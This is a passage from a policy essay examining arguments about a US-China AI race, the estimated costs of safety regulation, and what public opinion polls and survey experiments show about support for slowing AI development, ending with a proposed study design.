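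It is also hard to tell whether talk of a race caused the rivalry or described it. China's plan came before most of the American speeches, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged from the start that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. Chip controls could have provoked China even if nobody had called them part of a race. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which introduces a collection of essays, makes a more modest version of the case. One contributor, Verity Harding, considers competition between nations inevitable but thinks calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration.

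### How China described the American calls to slow down

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. In that statement, Guo criticised the hostility towards China but did not address whether AI is advancing too fast. An American who wants China to join a slowdown therefore has a practical reason to leave out the claim that China must not win.

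*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, examines Anthropic's June essay on a conditional pause. It notes that the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before publishing the essay and released two powerful models five days after. The paper says it is commercially understandable for Anthropic to stress safety at such a moment. Most of the critics it quotes are American, including David Sacks and Sam Altman, so the suspicion is not unique to China.

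The Fudan scholars also question whether a pause could work. They argue that it would be hard to verify, and that arms treaties usually cover stable technologies, while AI might advance by several generations during the negotiations. They also distrust Anthropic for helping American intelligence agencies while asking the world to pause, and warn that such calls could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition". Eight days after Anthropic's essay, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, which can only have strengthened this concern.

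Still, the Fudan scholars write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". American writers make the same argument about China. Neither group says what its own country would do if it could verify that the other had stopped.

### What safety rules would cost the United States

Many Americans who oppose AI regulation say it would hand the lead to China. Alexander tries to estimate how much regulation would set America back in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). The safety bills he considers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that testing would cost about a thousandth as much as training a frontier model. People who worked at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten, mostly because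 of delay and complexity, which gives 1 per cent. He allows another 1 per cent for later rules on outside audits and on tracking where chips are.

He put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one, so a 2 per cent increase in costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He also equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the advantage, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. Even if they doubled the cost of training, America would lose only about four to seven months.

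Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, ten times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed exports of advanced chips. He calls some opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, inconsistent for invoking the race while supporting those exports. He also thinks safety rules might help America because they push companies to protect their models from spies.

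This is a good answer to people who oppose disclosure and testing in the name of the race, but it has limits. The lead may be shorter than Alexander assumed. In the AI Futures Project scenario in *Why America Wins*, China trails by only three to six months. Some rules also take up time rather than money. A rule that held back every new model for a month would use up a third of a three-month lead, however many chips America had. Other rules are meant to slow development, and in Gan's model, a country that adopted the common rule alone would lose a six-month lead in little more than a year.

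Abiri reaches a similar conclusion from a nearly opposite premise. Alexander thinks America has room for safety measures because its lead in computing power is large, whereas Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last and that it makes no sense to give up lasting protections for a temporary advantage. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Someone who opposes even light rules because of China has to show that the lead is durable enough to matter but fragile enough for a 2 per cent cost to endanger it.

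### What a short explanation needs

An explanation can persuade people without being accurate. An accurate one has to give the reason for the hurry, which is that each developer gains by being ahead and fears falling behind. It has to say that a disaster could harm everyone, including the winner, and that experts disagree about how likely this is. It should also make clear that each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, that they can check on one another, and that they choose more than once. It should not present China's intentions as settled. For example:

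> Several companies are hurrying to build more powerful AI, partly to beat one another and partly, they say, to beat China. Each gains by being ahead and fears being left behind. But speed leaves less time for safety, and a disaster could harm everyone, including the winner. Experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is. A developer that slows down alone may lose its place without making the world much safer. If all slow down together, each may be better off, provided they can check on one another. Developers keep choosing how fast to go, so they can still slow down after a race has begun.

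## Whether race arguments persuade

Some pollsters ask whether it matters that the United States leads in AI, and others make people choose between the lead and caution. These polls bear on whether the public accepts the case for racing, but they cannot show that an argument changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers have to give the argument to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who did not read it.

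### How much Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults in late June how important it is for the United States to lead the world in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Forty-three per cent called it extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Republicans rated it as more important than Democrats did, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to call it extremely or very important.

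RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Asked to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. Their concern about China becoming the leader was about as high. RAND gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest America must win. It paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

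The two polls' results are closer than their titles suggest. About three quarters of Americans see at least some importance in leading, and about four in ten feel strongly about it. The preference for leading is therefore broad, but "must-win" describes only the view of those who feel strongly.

Asking people how important a goal is also doesn't make them trade it off against anything else, so they can call every goal important. For *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about several goals the government might pursue. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the lowest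 of the six goals Ortutay and Sanders list.

RAND found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership in it as more important, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many people care about the lead because of the opportunities AI offers, while their worry about China reflects a general view of the country. If so, rating American leadership as important is poor evidence that someone accepts the argument about rivals, because they may want America to lead in AI for its opportunities, as they might in medicine.

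Many people also think the United States has already lost its lead. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, only 12 per cent thought the United States was, and the rest were undecided or saw a tie. Warnings about losing the lead may sound odd to people who think China is already ahead.

### When caution has a price

When pollsters ask people to choose between caution and leading in AI, caution usually gets more support, but the margin depends on what people think they would give up. In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, interviewed 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that America would be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

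Later polls put the choice in other ways. Change Research asked registered voters about stricter rules in March 2025 and again in April 2026 (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Fox News asked voters to choose between care and speed (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Two more polls appeared in September 2026, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, one from Politico (summarised in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*) and one from Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

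| Poll | The cautious choice | Its stated price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | None, though the other choice is to be first | 75% in both parties for caution |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home | American companies become less competitive | Majority for caution |
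| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks to the United States | None, though the other choice is to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for caution |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | China may take the lead | Majority for caution |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk | America may fall behind | Respondents split |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower development | 86% to 9% for caution |

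The majorities for caution are largest when pollsters don't explicitly say that it would mean losing the lead. A respondent could tell Fox News that AI needs care while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway. The AI Policy Institute's careful option even includes keeping dangerous tools from foreign adversaries, so someone whose main fear is China has a good reason to choose it. Quinnipiac presented slower development as a downside of caution but didn't mention a rival that could take advantage of it.

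Results are closer when poll questions present falling behind as a consequence. Change Research still found a majority for stricter rules, and more Republicans for regulation than against it. Politico's respondents were split on slowing down, although 63 per cent of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Differences in the polls' dates, samples and wording could explain the gap. Respondents may see "stricter rules" as a constraint on companies but "slowing down" as a constraint on their own country. The Politico poll also came out during a public argument in which President Trump opposed a slowdown because of China, which may have affected the answers.

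### What the alternative does to the answer

The AI Policy Institute's own later survey shows how much a result can depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the responses of 1,007 likely voters, surveyed on 10 and 11 June through opt-in online panels. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, but 21 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

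The institute reads the first result as a rejection of unregulated AI rather than a call for prohibition, which seems right. It also found that support for an identically worded local ban on data centres fell by 19 points when safety rules were added to the alternative. A poll that offers only speed and care therefore shows that people prefer care to speed, but not how they would rank speed against losing to China, or either of these against a slowdown that China joined.

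The format of a question also affects the results. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question. Three agree-or-disagree statements drew even more support, including 82 per cent for one saying that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so these figures probably overstate how firm the support is. In the contest that standards won by 78 per cent to 8, the losing side, as the institute describes it, relied on making users responsible for illegal acts. It might have done better if it had relied on the need to beat China.

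### How people can want both

Change Research's 2025 survey found that majorities favor keeping America's lead in AI, slowing China's AI development, and setting stricter rules at home. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and safety, and that most choose safety when they have to pick one.

Other explanations involve no sacrifice. People may doubt that the rules would make America lose its lead, even when a pollster tells them to assume so. Alexander doubts it too, and estimates that current safety bills would cause a delay of a few days. People may also see the lead as a means to safety. In the 2024 poll, 50 per cent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. The first position is both cautious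 about AI and hawkish about China. It resembles Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader could use its lead for safety, but it doesn't share his haste to build.

None of the questions in the table specifies how China would respond. Someone asked to accept "falling behind" has to imagine one country slowing down while the other continues. In a stag hunt, that is the worst outcome for the country that slows down, and a person who rejects it may still be willing to slow down together with the rival. So the split in Politico's poll is evidence about support for unilateral restraint, but it provides little evidence about support for an agreement.

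### Opinion after the calls to slow down

By the end of September 2026, several heads of AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, and most Americans agreed with them about the pace. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent found the speed about right and 8 per cent found it too slow. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast". When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

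The executives seem to have joined an existing majority rather than persuaded people to form one. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, before the employees' statement and Amodei's essay. Only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Public concern about AI is broad but may not be deep. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so its sponsor had no reason to make AI look unimportant. People with weakly held views are easier to persuade in either direction, and their answers depend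 more on how the question is worded.

These findings all concern Americans. People in a country with no chance of leading in AI have less to lose from caution and might answer differently. In an older comparison, from 2017 and 2018, 88 per cent of people in the European Union and 82 per cent of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but this covers only the first half of the trade-off.

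### An experiment with three texts

The American half of that comparison comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, who also ran an experiment on race arguments. They registered their analysis in advance and used the polling company YouGov to survey 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the research.

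Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military systems. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others, in three groups of about 500, each read a further text:

- The nationalist text reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior security official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project and thought China was on a path to "getting there first".
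- The war-risks text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk calling the contest for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and hoped researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

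Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if that meant giving up some US advantages. The answers, given here in per cent, are from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. The remaining respondents were neutral, didn't know or skipped the question.

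| Text | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further text | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Nationalist | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| War risks | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

The nationalist text, the nearest of the three to "China will win", had no effect on support for military investment, and the common-humanity text changed it little. The only effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risks text reduced support. The share of people who agreed with investment fell by 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the average answer fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, puts the reduction at 27 per cent, which is presumably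 the fall relative to the control group's average rather than a fall of 27 percentage points. The report's summary says support "slightly" decreased.

Even this effect is uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 65 comparisons, by a rough calculation from the published answers. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons, so the probability that at least one would show such a gap by chance is about 9 per cent. The common-humanity text had no such effect, which is strange because only its closing quotation was different. "World War Three" may be more vivid than Hawking's warning, or the effect may not be real.

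The failure of the nationalist text is weak evidence too. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, and the statement about investment mentions the danger of falling behind China, so everyone had seen the race argument before answering and the text could only add more of it. With groups of this size, the experiment could also easily have missed a real change of 4 or 5 points.

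### Whether people see a trade-off

Zhang and Dafoe were more struck that the two answers were almost unrelated. People who wanted more military investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. The correlation between the answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that people treated the two policies as strict alternatives and 0 that the answers were unrelated. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the war-risks text brought it to −0.12, the strongest correlation in any of the four groups but still very weak.

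They conclude that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-off, because many people don't see that arming may make cooperation less likely. They suggest testing opinion articles or videos that make this point. The idea is plausible and the experiment gives a reason to try it, but there is no evidence yet from the experiment that it works, because none of the three texts explained the trade-off.

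Supporting both investment and an agreement is not obviously a mistake. A government may invest in order to have something to bargain with, and a country that is far behind may have little to offer a rival in exchange for restraint. People who reason this way have considered the trade-off and think investment helps an agreement. A better experiment would ask respondents whether they think investment helps or hinders an agreement before assuming that they need the trade-off explained.

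The survey is also more than eight years old and concerns weapons. Its respondents had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and no head of a leading AI company was telling them that its product might be catastrophic. Public views of China's abilities have changed as well. In 2018, 53 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. That seven-point gap is much smaller than the one Pew found in 2026, though Pew asked for a direct comparison.

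### Arguments that convince without deciding

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a policy, rate each argument, and only then choose. Experts from both sides review the texts. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the questionnaire for a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

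One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone can use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The respondents rated ten arguments about it, including these:

| Argument | Side | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors, so caution is worth some lost innovation | For | 40% | 84% |
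| AI errors have already done widespread, irreversible harm | For | 47% | 84% |
| Caution will hurt innovation and forfeit benefits | Against | 20% | 60% |
| Industry can deal with risks faster than government | Against | 22% | 64% |
| Tests will let federal officials impose their own values | Against | 25% | 69% |

In the end 79 per cent favoured the tests, including 84 per cent of Republicans. Since 69 per cent had found the argument about federal officials at least somewhat convincing, at least 48 per cent of all respondents must have found it so and still favoured the tests. A poll that found 60 or 70 per cent "convinced" by a race argument would therefore not show that the argument had changed what they wanted.

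The first argument in the table, which supports regulation, is about a race between companies. It was among the most successful of the ten. None of the ten is about China winning. The closest argument in the survey was that a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without human control, could limit the United States and its allies and give an advantage to enemies that use such weapons. According to Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, yet 74 per cent favoured it, with almost no difference between the parties.

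At least a third of respondents must have accepted the point about enemies and still wanted the treaty. They may have thought the weapons were the greater danger. But a treaty also addresses the worry about enemies, because it binds them too, and this one included an international agency to enforce it. In an earlier survey of 3,610 registered voters, the Program for Public Consultation also found support for an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Together with the split over falling behind, these results suggest that fear of rivals reduces support for slowing down alone more than it reduces support for a rule that binds everyone. The surveys are too different to estimate how much more.

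Because everyone reads every argument, the method cannot isolate the effect of any one. No group saw the proposal without the argument about enemies, and nobody recorded opinions before the briefing. Support for the weapons treaty fell from 81 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in 2025, but the drop could reflect events or a change in the sample from registered voters to all adults.

### Whom the argument might move

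The argument that others will build AI anyway should matter only to people who think the risks outweigh the benefits, and how many people think so depends on the question they are asked. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, 34 per cent expected more good than harm, and 13 per cent had no opinion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17 per cent a positive one, while the other 41 per cent gave neither answer. Quinnipiac pressed people to choose a side, so its 13 per cent probably includes only those who still would not choose.

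A campaign for racing cannot count on people's support just because they are optimistic about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported safety standards that slow development. Even if everyone who withheld support was an optimist, about six in ten optimists would still have supported the standards.

Two surveys from June 2026 give a rough idea of where worry about AI overlaps with the wish to lead in it. They use slightly different age bands and party definitions.

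| Group | Leading is extremely or very important (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 47% |
| Women | 36% | 65% |
| Republicans | 54% | 52% |
| Democrats | 34% | 61% |
| Youngest (under 30; under 35) | 26% | 41% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 73% |

The sex and the party that care most about American leadership in AI are also less worried about the technology. This is consistent with the idea that many people want the US to lead because they like the technology or distrust China, rather than because they fear AI and would therefore prefer that Americans build it. Older people are the exception, since they are both the most worried about AI and the most attached to American leadership, which is the combination addressed by the argument that rivals will build AI anyway. But these are group averages, and the older people who worry may not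 be the ones who want the US to lead.

Politico's poll allows a slightly firmer inference about individuals. If half the respondents would not accept falling behind, and 63 per cent said that AI might destroy humanity, then at least 13 per cent of the sample held both views. These people may have accepted the argument about rivals, or they may have thought the possibility remote and the benefits of AI worth the risk.

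The closest evidence on inevitability comes from a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Nearly three quarters nevertheless supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. At least a fifth must have both expected superhuman AI and wanted slow development, so believing that it will happen anyway does not by itself make people give up on restraint. But the race argument depends on people expecting a rival to build it nearly as soon, which is a stronger belief than expecting it to arrive some day.

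### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests whether the argument that others will build AI anyway affects people who fear AI differently from those who welcome it or are unsure. Zhang and Dafoe came closest, because the survey containing their experiment also asked about the effects of machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than people. Thirty-four per cent expected the effects to be bad on balance or extremely bad, and 26 per cent expected them to be good. Someone could break down the experiment's results by that answer, but only about 170 pessimists and 130 optimists read each text, and the texts were about weapons.

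In a new experiment, researchers should first ask people to rate the benefits and the risks of advanced AI separately. They should do this about a week before people read any of the texts, so that the ratings don't affect their responses. They should also ask about the beliefs that the argument is meant to change: how likely others are to build such AI if the leading American company stopped, how much later they would build it, and whether they would be more or less careful.

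Within each group, respondents would then read one of four texts of equal length, assigned at random:

- a neutral description of AI development that mentions no rival;
- the argument that if one company stops, others will build the same thing nearly as soon;
- the argument that if America slows down, China will win;
- an explanation that each developer may be better off if all slow down, provided they can check on one another.

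Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions. Should a leading company that considers AI dangerous go on building it? Should the United States slow down if China does not? Should it slow down if China verifiably does the same? Should one law bind all developers? These must be asked separately because a worried person who follows the logic of the argument about rivals would become more willing to let the company build, but no less willing to support a common rule. If support for the common rule also fell, people would be drawing a conclusion the argument doesn't imply, such as that restraint is hopeless.

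Optimists provide a second check, because they already have no objection to building and the argument should hardly move them. If the text about China moved them as much as it moved the pessimists, it would probably be working through national pride or dislike of China. The undecided are harder to predict, because an argument that begins by granting that AI is dangerous could make them more afraid of it, and so less willing to let anyone build it.

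Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 55 per cent, it would need about 390 readers of each text in each group, so comparing two texts among the undecided would take 780 people. Finding them would mean recruiting 6,000 people if 13 per cent of the public is undecided, as in Quinnipiac's poll, or 1,900 if 41 per cent is, as Annenberg's figures suggest. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. Showing that an argument works better on one group than on another takes about twice as many people in each group as showing that it works at all.

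Researchers could also vary who makes the argument. The heads of AI companies most often say that others will build AI anyway, but three quarters of Americans distrust them, and the same words might persuade more people if they came from a scientist or a general. A second interview a month later would show whether any change in opinion had lasted. The study could also be run in China, with the countries' names swapped, to test whether "America will win" has the same effect there.
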